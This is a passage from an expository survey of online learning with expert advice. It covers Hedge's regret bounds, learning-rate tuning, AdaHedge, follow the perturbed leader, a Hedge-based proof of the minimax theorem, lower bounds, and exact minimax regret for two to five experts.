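Slivkins proves a bound of 2√2 × √(T ln K) for Hedge, four times the bound above, or 429 in the example. The lecture notes by Singla (2022), *Online Learning for Full and Partial Feedback*, and the main text of *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* prove √(2T ln K), twice the bound above, or 215. The textbook leaves the sharper bound above as an exercise. All of them analyse essentially the same algorithm, and the bounds differ because of step 3, where the proof needs an upper limit on the average of e^(−η × cost).

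Singla bounds the exponential with a parabola, using e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. The resulting penalty in each round is η/2 times the average squared cost, and the average squared cost can be as large as 1. Hoeffding's lemma uses the variance instead, which is at most 1/4. When every expert has a cost of 1, for example, the average squared cost is at its maximum, but the variance is zero and Hedge adds nothing to its regret. Over T rounds, the parabola gives a second term of ηT/2 in the regret bound, while Hoeffding's lemma gives ηT/8. Once η is tuned, the bound grows with the square root of this term's coefficient, so a coefficient four times as large doubles the bound.

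Slivkins writes the weight update as multiplication by (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is close to η if both are small, and bounds this by the straight line 1 − ε × cost. Hedge's cost is therefore at most (1/ε) ln(1/(1 − ε)) times the best expert's cost, plus (ln K)/ε. He then rounds the multiplier up to 1 + 2ε, which gives a penalty of at most 2εT. The coefficient 2 is sixteen times 1/8, so the bound with the best choice of ε is four times as large. Much of this difference comes from the rounding. For small ε the multiplier is about 1 + ε/2, and with that value the straight line also gives roughly √(2T ln K).

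A loose proof can lead to a worse choice of η. Slivkins's formula sets ε at about 0.011 in the example, a quarter of the best value. With that choice, even the sharp analysis guarantees only that regret is at most 227, compared with 107 at the best value.

The cruder proofs are still useful. Singla's proof works for non-negative costs of any size, including costs above 1, which arise when an algorithm has to estimate costs it cannot see. In *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, Nikolaou and Terzi (2026) use exponential weights in this way to choose sets of items, and subtract 1 from every reward so that the rewards have the sign the analysis requires. The straight-line proof gives a penalty that depends on the best expert's cost instead of the number of rounds.

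### When T is unknown

The best learning rate depends on T, which the forecaster may not know in advance. The simplest remedy is the "doubling trick", which divides the game into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on rounds, and restarts Hedge in each block with the best learning rate for that length. The bound for each block is √2 times the bound for the previous one, so for any T the total is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times the bound for known T. In the example with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the total is at most 366.

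Doubling multiplies the regret bound by a smaller factor when regret grows faster, because the last block then accounts for a larger share of the total. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies doubling to an algorithm whose regret grows like T^(2/3), which multiplies the bound by at most 2.71.

Each restart discards what the algorithm has learned about the experts. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore favors a learning rate that decreases each round. In round t, the algorithm can use η = 2√(ln K / t) and recompute each expert's weight from all its past costs. The regret is then at most √(T ln K) for every T, or 152 in the example, which is only √2 times the bound for known T.

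*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) shows that a falling rate also does better than both a constant rate and doubling in some easier cases, including when costs come from a stable random process. The high early rate lets the algorithm settle on a clearly better expert without waiting as long as the worst case would require.

It is unclear whether the regret bound must be √2 times larger when T is unknown. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) solves the problem for K = 2. The best possible bound that holds at every time t is about 0.65√t, compared with 0.83√t for Hedge with a falling rate. According to *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022), it was unknown for general K whether any algorithm can guarantee less than √(T ln K) without knowing T, or whether the lower bound for known T can be raised when T is unknown.

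### When the best expert's cost is low

If the best expert has paid only 100 units in 10,000 rounds, a regret of 107 more than doubles that cost. Freund and Schapire's original analysis gives a better guarantee in this case. They write β for e^(−η) and use the straight-line limit on β^cost, which leads to

H ≤ [L ln(1/β) + ln K] / (1 − β).

Rounds in which the best expert's cost is zero do not increase this bound. They also use a result of Vovk's to show that no algorithm whose guarantee holds for every number of experts can improve both the factor on L and the factor on ln K.

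Suppose the forecaster knows in advance that L will be no more than some number U. Then β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln K / U)) gives

H − L ≤ √(2U ln K) + ln K.

With ten experts and U = 100, the regret is at most 24, however long the game lasts. The learning rate is about 0.19, more than four times the rate for 10,000 rounds when U is unknown. The algorithm can react more strongly to each cost because an expert with a low total cost has few bad rounds that could wrongly lower its weight. If U is more than about a quarter of T, the general bound √(T ln K / 2) is lower.

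The forecaster may not know U either. One option is to double again, restarting whenever the best expert's cost exceeds the current guess. De Rooij and colleagues avoid restarts with AdaHedge, which sets its learning rate from a quantity it can measure. For a fixed η, define the "mix loss" of a round as −(1/η) ln(W(t)/W(t−1)). By the telescoping in step 4, the mix losses add up to at most L + (ln K)/η. The rest of the regret is the sum of the gaps between Hedge's expected cost and the mix loss in each round. Hoeffding's lemma limits each gap to η/8, but the actual gap is often far smaller, for example when one expert has nearly all the weight or when all the experts have similar costs.

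AdaHedge adds up the actual gaps and sets η to ln K divided by their sum so far. It starts as follow the leader, with an infinite learning rate, and slows down only as the gaps accumulate. Its regret is at most

2√(L(T − L)/T × ln K) + (16/3) ln K + 2,

and it needs to know neither T nor L. In the example, this is 44 when the best expert pays 100 and 166 when he pays 5,000, the worst case. The bound is also 44 when he pays 9,900. That is useful when a cost stands for a missed reward and even the best expert earns very little. The forecasting methods in the section on Météo-France have related bounds that depend on how much the costs vary.

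AdaHedge can still lower its learning rate too much. Suppose one of two experts has a cost of 1 in each of the first two rounds, and the cost of 1 then alternates between them. The other expert never loses the lead, so follow the leader has a regret of at most 1. For AdaHedge, every round adds to the sum of the gaps and lowers the learning rate. This makes the weights more even and later gaps larger than they would have been, and the regret is close to the worst case. De Rooij and his co-authors therefore propose FlipFlop, which switches between follow the leader and AdaHedge whenever the gaps accumulated under one become too large compared with those under the other. Its regret is within a constant factor of both follow the leader's actual regret and AdaHedge's guarantee.

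### Follow the perturbed leader

Another way to repair follow the leader is to add a random amount to each expert's total cost and pick the expert with the lowest result. Hannan used this method in 1957, and Kalai and Vempala developed it further in 2003. If the random amounts are typically of size 1/η, one more round of costs changes the pick with a probability of only about η, so an adversary gains little from knowing who is ahead. With a suitable distribution, the regret again consists of a part of order (ln K)/η and a part of order ηT. For one distribution the method is equivalent to Hedge, although De Rooij and colleagues describe the two approaches as radically different. If the algorithm subtracts fresh Gumbel noise, divided by η, from every total, it picks each expert with exactly the same probability as Hedge. The method is practical when the set of experts is huge but structured,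 such as all the routes through a city. Adding noise to each street lets a standard shortest-path program find the route with the lowest noisy total, whereas a direct implementation of Hedge would have to store a weight for every route.

### A proof of the minimax theorem

Hedge also leads to a short proof of a central theorem of game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column. The entry where they meet is the row player's loss and the column player's gain. In rock, paper, scissors, the row player's loss is 1 for a defeat, ½ for a tie and 0 for a win. Either player may choose at random, and we then consider the expected loss.

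Let V₁ be the lowest expected loss that the row player can guarantee if he has to announce his probabilities before the column player chooses. Let V₂ be his expected loss if the column player has to announce first and does so as well as possible. Moving second cannot hurt, so V₂ ≤ V₁. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two are equal. In rock, paper, scissors, both are ½, because a player who chooses each move with probability one third has the same expected loss whatever the opponent does. The equality depends on randomization, since a player who had to announce a single move would always lose.

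To prove the theorem, Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, need only show that V₁ ≤ V₂. They treat the K rows as experts and let Hedge play the game T times. In each round, the column player sees Hedge's probabilities and picks the column that maximizes Hedge's expected loss. The entries in that column are the experts' costs for the round.

1. Take the average of Hedge's probabilities over the T rounds, and suppose the row player announces this average. Whatever column the other player picks, the expected loss is the average, over the rounds, of what Hedge would have lost to that column.
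2. Hedge actually faced the worst column in every round, so this loss is at most Hedge's average expected cost, H/T. Therefore V₁ ≤ H/T.
3. By the regret bound, H/T ≤ L/T + √(ln K / (2T)), where L is now the total cost of the best single row.
4. Suppose instead that the column player announces a mixture in which each column's probability is the share of rounds in which he picked it. The row player's best reply is then the best single row, with an expected loss of L/T. (A mixture of rows cannot do better, because its loss is an average of theirs.) The column player may have a better mixture to announce, so L/T ≤ V₂.

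Together these steps give V₁ ≤ V₂ + √(ln K / (2T)). V₁ and V₂ do not depend on T, and the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, so V₁ ≤ V₂.

The proof also gives a way to find good strategies. After T rounds, the average of Hedge's probabilities guarantees a loss within √(ln K / (2T)) of the game's value. For a game with 1,000 rows, about 34,500 rounds are enough to come within 0.01. The column player's mixture is just as close to optimal, and it uses at most T columns even if the table has far more.

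In repeated play, Hedge uses only the column of losses from each round, not the whole table. Freund and Schapire note that Hannan's earlier algorithm required the whole table in advance. Hedge can also lose less than the game's value against a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Choosing each move with probability one third loses ½ per round on average, while always playing paper loses 0.375. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected average loss is at most 0.382, even without prior information about the opponent's habits.

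Freund and Schapire apply the theorem to boosting, which combines many weak rules into an accurate one. Let each row be a yes/no rule and each column a labelled example, with an entry of 1 if the rule gets the example wrong. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some rule has a weighted error of at most 0.4. Then V₂ is at most 0.4, and by the minimax theorem so is V₁. So one set of weights on the rules ensures that, for every example, the rules that get it wrong have at most 40 per cent of the total weight, and a vote with those weights therefore classifies every example correctly.

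## Experts who guess by coin toss

Hedge guarantees a regret of at most √(T ln K / 2), but its proof doesn't show whether another algorithm could do better. To find out, suppose that a fair coin decides the weather each day, and that each of the K experts also tosses a coin to choose between "rain" and "dry". Each expert's cost is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other experts and of the past. An algorithm's expected cost is ½ per round and T/2 in total, whichever experts it picks. Past costs don't help predict future ones, so Hedge does no better on average than picking the same expert every day.

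The best expert is the luckiest one, whose total is usually below T/2. The algorithm's expected regret is the average amount by which that total falls below T/2.

This regret is an average over random tables of costs, so at least one table must give the algorithm a regret that high or higher. An oblivious adversary who knows the algorithm can fix that table in advance. *Dying Experts* (2019) also replaces the worst table with a random one, which cannot raise the regret. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a regret below the luckiest expert's average margin.

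### The luckiest of K experts

An expert's total cost over T rounds has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, which is 50 for T = 10,000. For large T, its distribution is close to a Gaussian (the bell curve). We therefore need to find how far the luckiest of K Gaussian draws lies from the mean, on average. Let X₁, …, X_K be the amounts by which the experts' total costs fall below T/2, each with mean 0 and variance σ² = T/4, and let M be the largest.

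1. For any s > 0, e^(sM) is one of the K numbers e^(sXᵢ), so it is at most their sum.
2. The average of e^(sX) for a Gaussian with mean 0 is e^(s²σ²/2). The average of e^(sM) is therefore at most K e^(s²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curves upward, so e^(s × average of M) is no larger than the average of e^(sM). Taking logarithms and dividing by s shows that the average of M is at most (ln K)/s + sσ²/2.

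With σ² = T/4, this limit is (ln K)/s + sT/8, which is Hedge's regret bound with s in place of η. Its lowest value is again √(T ln K / 2).

The luckiest draw also comes close to this limit when K is large. The chance that one Gaussian draw exceeds its mean by x standard deviations is roughly e^(−x²/2), apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. Among K draws, at least one will probably be that far above its mean as long as K e^(−x²/2) is not small, so x can reach about √(2 ln K). Multiplying by the standard deviation, √T/2, gives √(T ln K / 2). Hedge's bound therefore has the best possible leading term, including the constant.

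For 10,000 rounds, the average margin and Hedge's bound compare as follows:

| K | Luckiest expert's average margin | Hedge's bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 125 | 152 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 243 | 263 | 0.93 |

The ratio approaches 1 only if T grows first and then K. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* prints the two limits in the opposite order, which would make the ratio approach 0. For example, with ten rounds and a million experts, on average nearly a thousand experts make no mistakes. The regret is then 5, half the number of rounds, while the formula gives 8.3.

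*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves an explicit lower bound for finite T and K that has the right constant in the limit. The bound is far from tight in games of ordinary size. For a million experts and 10,000 rounds it is about 21, while the actual margin is 243, and for ten experts it is negative.

### Two experts who always disagree

With two experts, the lower total is the average of the two totals minus half the gap between them. Any algorithm's expected total equals the expected average, so its expected regret is half the expected final gap.

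If the experts toss separate coins, they are both right or both wrong in half of the rounds, and the gap between their totals does not change. In the other half, one of them gains a point on the other. Over 10,000 rounds, the gap is a random walk of about 5,000 steps. A walk of n steps ends at an average distance of about √(2n/π) from its start, which is 56 here, so the regret is about half that, or 28.

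If one expert always predicts rain and the other always predicts dry weather, while the coin still decides the weather, exactly one of them is wrong each day. The random walk then takes all 10,000 steps and ends about 80 from its start, so the regret is about 40, or √(T/2π). Opposed experts are harder than independent ones because their costs differ in every round. When both experts have the same cost, the choice between them makes no difference and neither pulls ahead, so the round adds nothing to the regret. With independent tosses, this happens in about half the rounds, which lowers the regret by a factor of √2.

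Cover showed that no adversary can force more than this against the best algorithm. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) gives the exact value for any T as half the expected distance a simple random walk travels in T steps.

*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) explains how Cover's algorithm achieves this against opposed experts. When the experts are level, the algorithm picks each with probability ½, and the regret rises by ½ whichever of them errs. When one expert is ahead, let p be the probability of picking the one behind. If the expert behind errs, the regret rises by p. If the leader errs, the regret falls by p, because the best expert's total has risen by 1 and the algorithm's expected total by only 1 − p.

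Cover's algorithm works backward from the last round, choosing p so that the adversary's two options lead to the same final regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is therefore about 39.9 on every sequence of opposed costs, even if one expert never errs. This is half the expected number of rounds that a random walk would start at zero, which is about 80.

The resulting p is the chance that the expert behind would finish ahead of the current leader if coin tosses decided all the later rounds, with a tie counting as half. For an expert who is 50 mistakes behind with 5,000 rounds to go, p is about 0.24. With only 100 rounds to go, it is practically zero.

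Follow the leader, by contrast, never picks the expert who is behind. Its regret is ½ for each round that starts with the experts tied. This also averages 39.9 against coin tosses, but it is 2,500 if the two experts take turns being wrong. Coin tosses therefore limit how low a regret any algorithm can guarantee, but they can't be used to tell good algorithms from bad ones.

Hedge is not optimal for two experts. Greenstreet and her co-authors note that with a fixed or falling learning rate, its regret can come arbitrarily close to √(T ln K / 2) in long games for any K. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, that is 59, compared with an optimal regret of 40. Cover's method requires costs of 0 and 1 and a table whose size grows with T². Greenstreet and her co-authors replace the random walk with Brownian motion, its continuous-time counterpart, to get an algorithm that handles any costs between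 0 and 1. It does a constant amount of computation per round, and its regret is at most √(T/2π) + 1.3. With three or more experts, too, an adversary can do better than independent tosses, as the next section shows.

### Luck, skill and pseudo-regret

The regret of 77 against ten coin-tossing experts does not mean that the algorithm chose poorly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains that regret compares the algorithm's single run with the best of K experts' runs, which has more chances to be lucky.

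Pseudo-regret removes this advantage by using the expert with the lowest expected total as the benchmark:

Pseudo-regret = E[Σₜ c(t, pick(t))] − minₑ E[Σₜ c(t, e)].

Here every expert's expected total is T/2, and so is every algorithm's, so every algorithm has a pseudo-regret of zero.

According to the textbook, pseudo-regret is the more reasonable measure when costs are random. A practical drawback is that it depends on the experts' expected costs, which a record of outcomes does not reveal. If the adversary has fixed the table in advance, the costs are not random, and pseudo-regret equals expected regret.

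The same difficulty arises when people judge forecasters by their records. If 1,000 people each guess 100 coin tosses, the best score will average about 66, and it would average more with a larger group. A score of 66 looks like skill, but the winner's expected score on the next 100 tosses is 50.

The expert with the fewest mistakes may be merely lucky even when another expert is skilled. Suppose one expert is wrong 49 per cent of the time and competes with 999 coin-tossers. Over 10,000 rounds, the skilled expert makes on average 100 fewer mistakes than the 5,000 expected from guessing, while the luckiest coin-tosser makes about 162 fewer. The skilled expert finishes first only about one time in eight. The advantage from skill grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the advantage from luck grows only like √T. Over 100,000 rounds, the two advantages are 1,000 and about 510 mistakes,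 and the skilled expert almost always finishes first.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found a similar effect in simulated tournaments where contestants state probabilities for, say, 100 events. The more accurate of two contestants is likely to score better, but in a large field the few most accurate contestants win less often than most people would expect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. He won the first one, in 2010, with rough estimates, and did much worse once his colleagues used data from FIFA and UEFA. He expects skill to matter more relative to luck as the number of predictions grows.

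### When one expert is clearly better

If each expert's costs come from a fixed distribution and one expert has the lowest mean, the algorithm can find that expert quickly. With full feedback, it only needs to follow the leader, the expert with the lowest average cost so far.

Suppose there are two experts whose mean costs differ by Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its mean, implies that the worse expert is level or ahead after t rounds with probability at most e^(−tΔ²/2). Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives an expected number of wrong picks of at most 1/(1 − e^(−Δ²/2)), or about 2/Δ². Each wrong pick adds Δ to the pseudo-regret, which is therefore at most about 2/Δ. For Δ = 0.1, this bound is about 20, regardless of the number of rounds.

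Adding more experts increases the pseudo-regret only a little. If nine experts are each worse than the best one by 0.1, one of them may well be ahead during about the first 440 rounds. After that, the chance that any of them leads falls exponentially, and the total is at most about 640 wrong picks, or a pseudo-regret of 64.

Hedge with a falling learning rate has a similar guarantee, even though the algorithm does not assume that the costs are random. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* bounds its pseudo-regret by (4 ln K + 25)/Δ for three or more experts. The proof divides the game into two phases. In the first, which lasts about (ln K)/Δ² rounds, noise obscures which expert is best, and the general worst-case bound limits the regret to the order of (ln K)/Δ. After that, the best expert's lead grows steadily, and the other experts' weights shrink fast enough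 to keep the remaining regret small.

With ten experts and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 342. The general bound for the same algorithm, √(T ln K), is lower for games of up to about 50,000 rounds but reaches 1,517 after a million rounds. If Hedge instead uses one learning rate tuned to T, its regret grows like √T in these easy cases.

No algorithm can guarantee pseudo-regret of smaller order than (ln K)/Δ for every set of distributions, and this bound grows as the difference Δ shrinks. A tiny difference does little harm in a short game, however, because the pseudo-regret cannot exceed TΔ when all the rivals are worse by Δ. The hardest case is an intermediate difference, with Δ near √(ln K / T), or about 0.015 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. The difference is then barely detectable by the end of the game, and the pseudo-regret is again of order √(T ln K).

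### Costs without a bounded variance

So far no cost has exceeded 1, so one round could not outweigh many others. Investment returns, electricity spot prices and network traffic have no such limit, and rare events can be enormous. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) allows costs of any size and assumes only that the mean of |cost|^(1+ε) is at most some number θ, for some 0 < ε ≤ 1. This limits the variance when ε = 1, but the variance can be infinite when ε is smaller.

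They prove that the lowest pseudo-regret an algorithm can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln K)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1, this bound is √(θT ln K), which grows at the familiar √T rate. For ε = ½ it grows like T^(2/3), and as ε approaches 0 its growth approaches proportionality to T. When a game becomes 100 times as long, the guaranteed gap per round falls by a factor of 10 with ε = 1, but only by a factor of about 4.6 with ε = ½.

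The lower bound comes from an example in which one hidden expert always has zero cost. Every other expert usually has zero cost but occasionally has a very large one. With θ = 1 and a mean cost of 0.1 for the bad experts, a bad expert can have a cost of 10 in one round out of 100 when ε = 1, or 100 in one round out of 1,000 when ε = ½. Until a bad expert has a nonzero cost, his record is identical to the perfect expert's. With 1,000 experts, an algorithm that always follows an expert with no cost so far has an expected regret of about 65 in the first case and 650 in the second. Full feedback does not remove this difficulty, because a bad expert's cost is zero in most rounds.

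Earlier algorithms, designed for ε = 1, leave a huge cost out of the update to the experts' weights but still count its square when setting the size of later updates. One rare huge cost can therefore make all later updates too small. For ε = ½ with K experts, this multiplies the regret by about K^(1/6), ignoring logarithms, or by 10 for a million experts.

Shibukawa and Ito change how the algorithm measures past volatility. The new measure still squares small deviations but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. The algorithm then achieves the best possible rate without being given ε or θ.

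When one expert is better by Δ, the regret can again stop growing with T, at a level of order (θ/Δ)^(1/ε) ln K. Halving Δ doubles this level when ε = 1 and quadruples it when ε = ½. An algorithm that knows ε and θ can achieve both this level and the best worst-case rate by using exponential weights and ignoring deviations above a threshold that rises over time. Without that knowledge, the best method given for both cases has an extra factor involving ln T, and it is still unknown whether any algorithm can avoid this factor.

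## The exact solution of the game with two to five experts

With three or more experts, the minimax regret is strictly between the lower bound from independent coin tosses and the upper bound that Hedge guarantees. Finding it exactly requires knowing the best play for both the algorithm and the adversary, which mathematicians have worked out for up to five experts in the limit of long games. The solution for three experts came in 2014 and the solution for five in September 2026. Most of this work concerns a version of the game whose length is random.

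### A game without a clock

Before each round, the game ends with probability δ. If δ is 1/10,000, the game lasts about 10,000 rounds on average. Both sides know δ, but neither knows when the game will end. The expected number of remaining rounds is the same however many they have played, so the best play depends only on the experts' records. In a game of fixed length, Cover's algorithm must also account for the number of rounds left.

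In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan first show that the adversary needs only costs of 0 and 1. Instead of giving an expert a cost of 0.3, the adversary can give the expert a cost of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This leaves the algorithm's expected cost unchanged, and the added randomness can lower but never raise the best expert's expected total.

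The adversary can also give every expert the same chance of being right in a given round. If one expert were more likely to be right than the others, the algorithm could follow that expert. Raising the others' chances to the same level would not help the algorithm, but it might help the eventual best expert.

Against such a balanced adversary, every algorithm has the same expected cost, even one that knows in advance when the game will end. The expected regret is then the expected difference between the experts' average total cost and the best expert's. While one expert is alone in the lead, that expert is as likely to be right as the algorithm, so the expected regret does not change. It rises only in rounds that start with a tie for first place, when the chance that at least one of the leaders is right can exceed the chance for any single expert. The adversary therefore wants as many ties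 as possible.

### The state and its value

The state of the game is a list x of the K experts' leads over the algorithm. An expert's lead is the algorithm's total cost so far minus his own. All leads start at 0, and the largest lead at the end of the game is the regret. Let V(x) be the expected final regret from state x if both sides play as well as possible.

In each round, the algorithm chooses its probabilities p and the adversary chooses a group G of experts who will be right. Then

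V(x) = δ × (largest lead in x) + (1 − δ) × min over p, max over G of [V(x + G) − p(G)].

Here x + G is the state x with 1 added to the lead of each expert in G, and p(G) is the probability that the algorithm follows an expert in G. We subtract p(G) because every lead is 1 lower when the algorithm is also right, which lowers the final regret by 1.

### Two experts

With two experts, only the gap d between them matters. Let f(d) be the expected final regret minus the leader's current lead, and let p be the probability that the algorithm follows the trailing expert. If the game continues, the adversary has two useful options.

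- **The leader is right and the other expert is wrong.** The gap grows to d + 1. The algorithm is wrong with probability p, so the leader's lead over it grows by p on average. The value becomes f(d + 1) + p.
- **The leader is wrong and the other expert is right.** The gap shrinks to d − 1, and the leader's lead over the algorithm falls by p on average. The value becomes f(d − 1) − p.

As in the game of fixed length, making both experts right or both wrong would only waste a round. A higher p raises the first value and lowers the second, so the algorithm does best when the two are equal:

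p = [f(d − 1) − f(d + 1)] / 2.

Both options then have the same value, which is the average of f(d − 1) and f(d + 1). Including the chance that the game ends gives

f(d) = (1 − δ) × [f(d − 1) + f(d + 1)] / 2.

When the experts are tied, the algorithm follows each with probability ½. Whichever of them is right, the gap becomes 1 and the new leader gains ½ on the algorithm, so f(0) = (1 − δ) × [f(1) + ½].

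These equations have solutions of the form f(d) = Cξ^d. Substituting this into the recursion gives a quadratic equation for ξ. One solution is greater than 1 and would make the remaining regret grow exponentially with the gap, which is impossible. The other solution, together with the equation for a tie, gives

ξ = [1 − √(1 − (1 − δ)²)] / (1 − δ) and C = (1 − δ) / [2√(1 − (1 − δ)²)].

The minimax regret from a tied start is f(0) = C, which is close to √2/4 divided by √δ when δ is small. For δ = 1/10,000 it is 35.4. The algorithm's probability of following the expert behind simplifies to

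p = ½ξ^d.

In the example, ξ is about 0.986, so the trailing expert gets a probability of 0.25 at a gap of 50 mistakes, 0.12 at 100 and 0.03 at 200. As in Cover's algorithm, this probability p is the chance that the trailing expert would finish first if coin tosses decided the later rounds. It equals ½ξ^d, where ξ^d is the chance of drawing level before the game ends and ½ is the chance of finishing first once level.

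Hedge instead follows the trailing expert with probability 1/(1 + e^(ηd)), a different function of the gap d. Gravin, Peres and Sivan prove that no learning rate makes Hedge optimal, and that no mixture of Hedge algorithms with different rates is optimal.

### From a recursion to a differential equation

With more experts, the recursion soon becomes too large to solve directly, but in a long game a differential equation can replace it. A typical game lasts about 1/δ rounds, and a random walk ends up about 1/√δ steps from its start in that time. Drenska and Kohn (2019), in *Prediction with Expert Advice*, therefore measure leads and regret in units of 1/√δ, which is 100 mistakes in the example. One round then changes a lead by at most h = √δ, or 0.01, so the values in neighbouring states are very close together. Let u(x) be the value in these units.

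1. **Expand the value after one round.** When the leads of the experts in G rise by h, u changes by about h times its slope in that direction plus h²/2 times its curvature. The slope is the sum of the derivatives ∂u/∂xₑ over the experts in G. The curvature is the second derivative of u when the leads of everyone in G rise together.

2. **Collect the terms in h.** They add up to h times the sum, over the experts in G, of ∂u/∂xₑ − pₑ. Raising every lead by the same amount raises the regret by that amount, so the derivatives add up to 1, just as the probabilities do. If the two lists differ, some expert's derivative is larger than his probability. The adversary could make only that expert right and gain an amount of order h, far more than any term in h². The algorithm must therefore set pₑ = ∂u/∂xₑ for every expert.

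3. **Collect the terms in h².** Dividing by h² and letting it shrink to zero leaves

u(x) = (largest lead in x) + ½ × (largest curvature of u over all groups G).

The derivatives of the solution are thus the algorithm's probabilities, and the group G with the largest curvature gives the adversary's best move. The experts outside G, taken as a group, have the same curvature as G, so the adversary can toss a fair coin to decide whether everyone in G is right and everyone else wrong, or the reverse. Every expert then has an even chance of being right, so the adversary is balanced.

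Drenska and Kohn prove that the rescaled values of the recursion converge to the unique solution of this equation that grows at most linearly. Their argument for the strategies is less rigorous because they assume that the solution is smooth.

We can check the equation with two experts. Write x₁ for the larger lead and x₂ for the smaller. The only useful division sets one expert against the other, and the solution is

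u = x₁ + (1/(2√2)) e^(−√2(x₁ − x₂)).

At a tie this is 1/(2√2), or √2/4, as before. The derivative with respect to x₂ is ½e^(−√2(x₁ − x₂)), which is the limit of ½ξ^d.

### Three experts

With three experts, the adversary can set any one of them against the other two. Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved this case exactly for every δ. In the limit, with the leads in the order x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, the value is

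u = x₁ + A/(2√2) + B/(6√2),

where A = e^(−√2(x₁ − x₂)) and B = e^(−√2(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)). The term with A is the same as in the game with two experts. The term with B is the extra regret caused by the third expert, and it vanishes as he falls behind.

To verify the formula, we compare the adversary's three options. If the adversary sets either the leader or the second expert against the other two, half the curvature is A/(2√2) + B/(6√2), as the equation requires. If it sets the third expert against the other two, half the curvature is 4B/(6√2), which is never larger because B is at most A. The first two options are therefore equally good in the limit.

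The derivatives again give the algorithm's probabilities, which are B/3 for the third expert, A/2 − B/6 for the second, and the rest for the leader. If δ is 1/10,000 and the leader is 50 mistakes ahead of the second expert and 100 ahead of the third, the algorithm follows the leader with probability about 0.73, the second expert with about 0.23, and the third with about 0.04. If all three are tied, each probability is one third and the value is √2/3.

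### The COMB adversary

Gravin and his co-authors used computer solutions of small games to find that the exactly optimal adversary for four experts is complicated. Its choice depends on δ and on the sizes of the gaps between the experts, not only on their order. They suspected that a much simpler adversary would do just as well in long games.

This adversary, called COMB, ranks the experts by their records and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experts in odd-numbered ranks are right and the others are wrong, and tails reverses this. Neighbours in the ranking always disagree, so the gap between them changes in every round.

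Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that for any number of experts, COMB forces the minimax regret from a tied start, apart from an error that becomes negligible in longer games. With two experts, COMB is Cover's adversary. With three, it sets the second expert against the other two, which is optimal in the limit. Gravin, Peres and Sivan calculated that with four experts COMB forces a regret of π/(4√2) divided by √δ, and their computer solutions approached the same number.

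A proof for every K would also have given a practical algorithm. A program could simulate COMB from the current standings until the game ended, then follow whichever expert finished first. Each step needs only a ranking of the experts and a coin toss.

In *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy* (2019), Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang proved the conjecture for four experts by solving the differential equation. Setting the first and fourth ranks against the second and third is as good as the comb strategy.

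In the same year, Chase reported computer evidence against the conjecture for five experts in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019). He compared COMB with another rank-based adversary in games of fixed length. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir later solved the equation numerically for up to ten experts. Their results also suggested that COMB is not always optimal with five or more experts, and suggested a specific replacement for five.

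### The exact values

The table gives the minimax regret when all the experts start tied. The column for random length assumes a mean of 10,000 rounds, and the last three columns assume exactly 10,000.

| K | Regret × √δ | Random length | Fixed length | Independent coin tosses | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 | 35 | 40 | 28 | 59 |
| 3 | √2/3 ≈ 0.471 | 47 | 53 | 42 | 74 |
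| 4 | π/(4√2) ≈ 0.555 | 56 | 63 | 51 | 83 |
| 5 | 45π²/(512√2) ≈ 0.613 | 61 | 69 | 58 | 90 |

In a game of fixed length with five experts, an algorithm that plays optimally lowers its regret guarantee from 90 to 69, while an adversary that plays optimally raises the regret it can force from 58 to 69.

The values for fixed length are larger than those for random stopping by a factor of 2/√π, or about 1.13. If the minimax regret after T rounds is c√T and the same adversary is optimal for every T, the value with random stopping is c times the average of √T. That average is √π/2, or about 0.886, times the square root of the mean length.

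### Five experts

Calder and Drenska posted their explicit solution for five experts in mid-September 2026. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026) independently derived the same value in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, which they posted shortly afterwards.

The optimal adversary puts the experts ranked first and third in one group and those ranked second, fourth and fifth in the other. COMB differs only in grouping the fifth with the first and third. Other divisions are equally good in some parts of the state space, but the optimal adversary's division is the only one based on rank alone that is optimal everywhere.

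The five-expert equation is harder to solve than the equations for two and three. With two or three experts, the adversary has an optimal division that sets the leader against everyone else. Along the line where the leader keeps being right, his lead grows without bound. One of the two possible terms in the solution would then grow exponentially, so that term can be ruled out.

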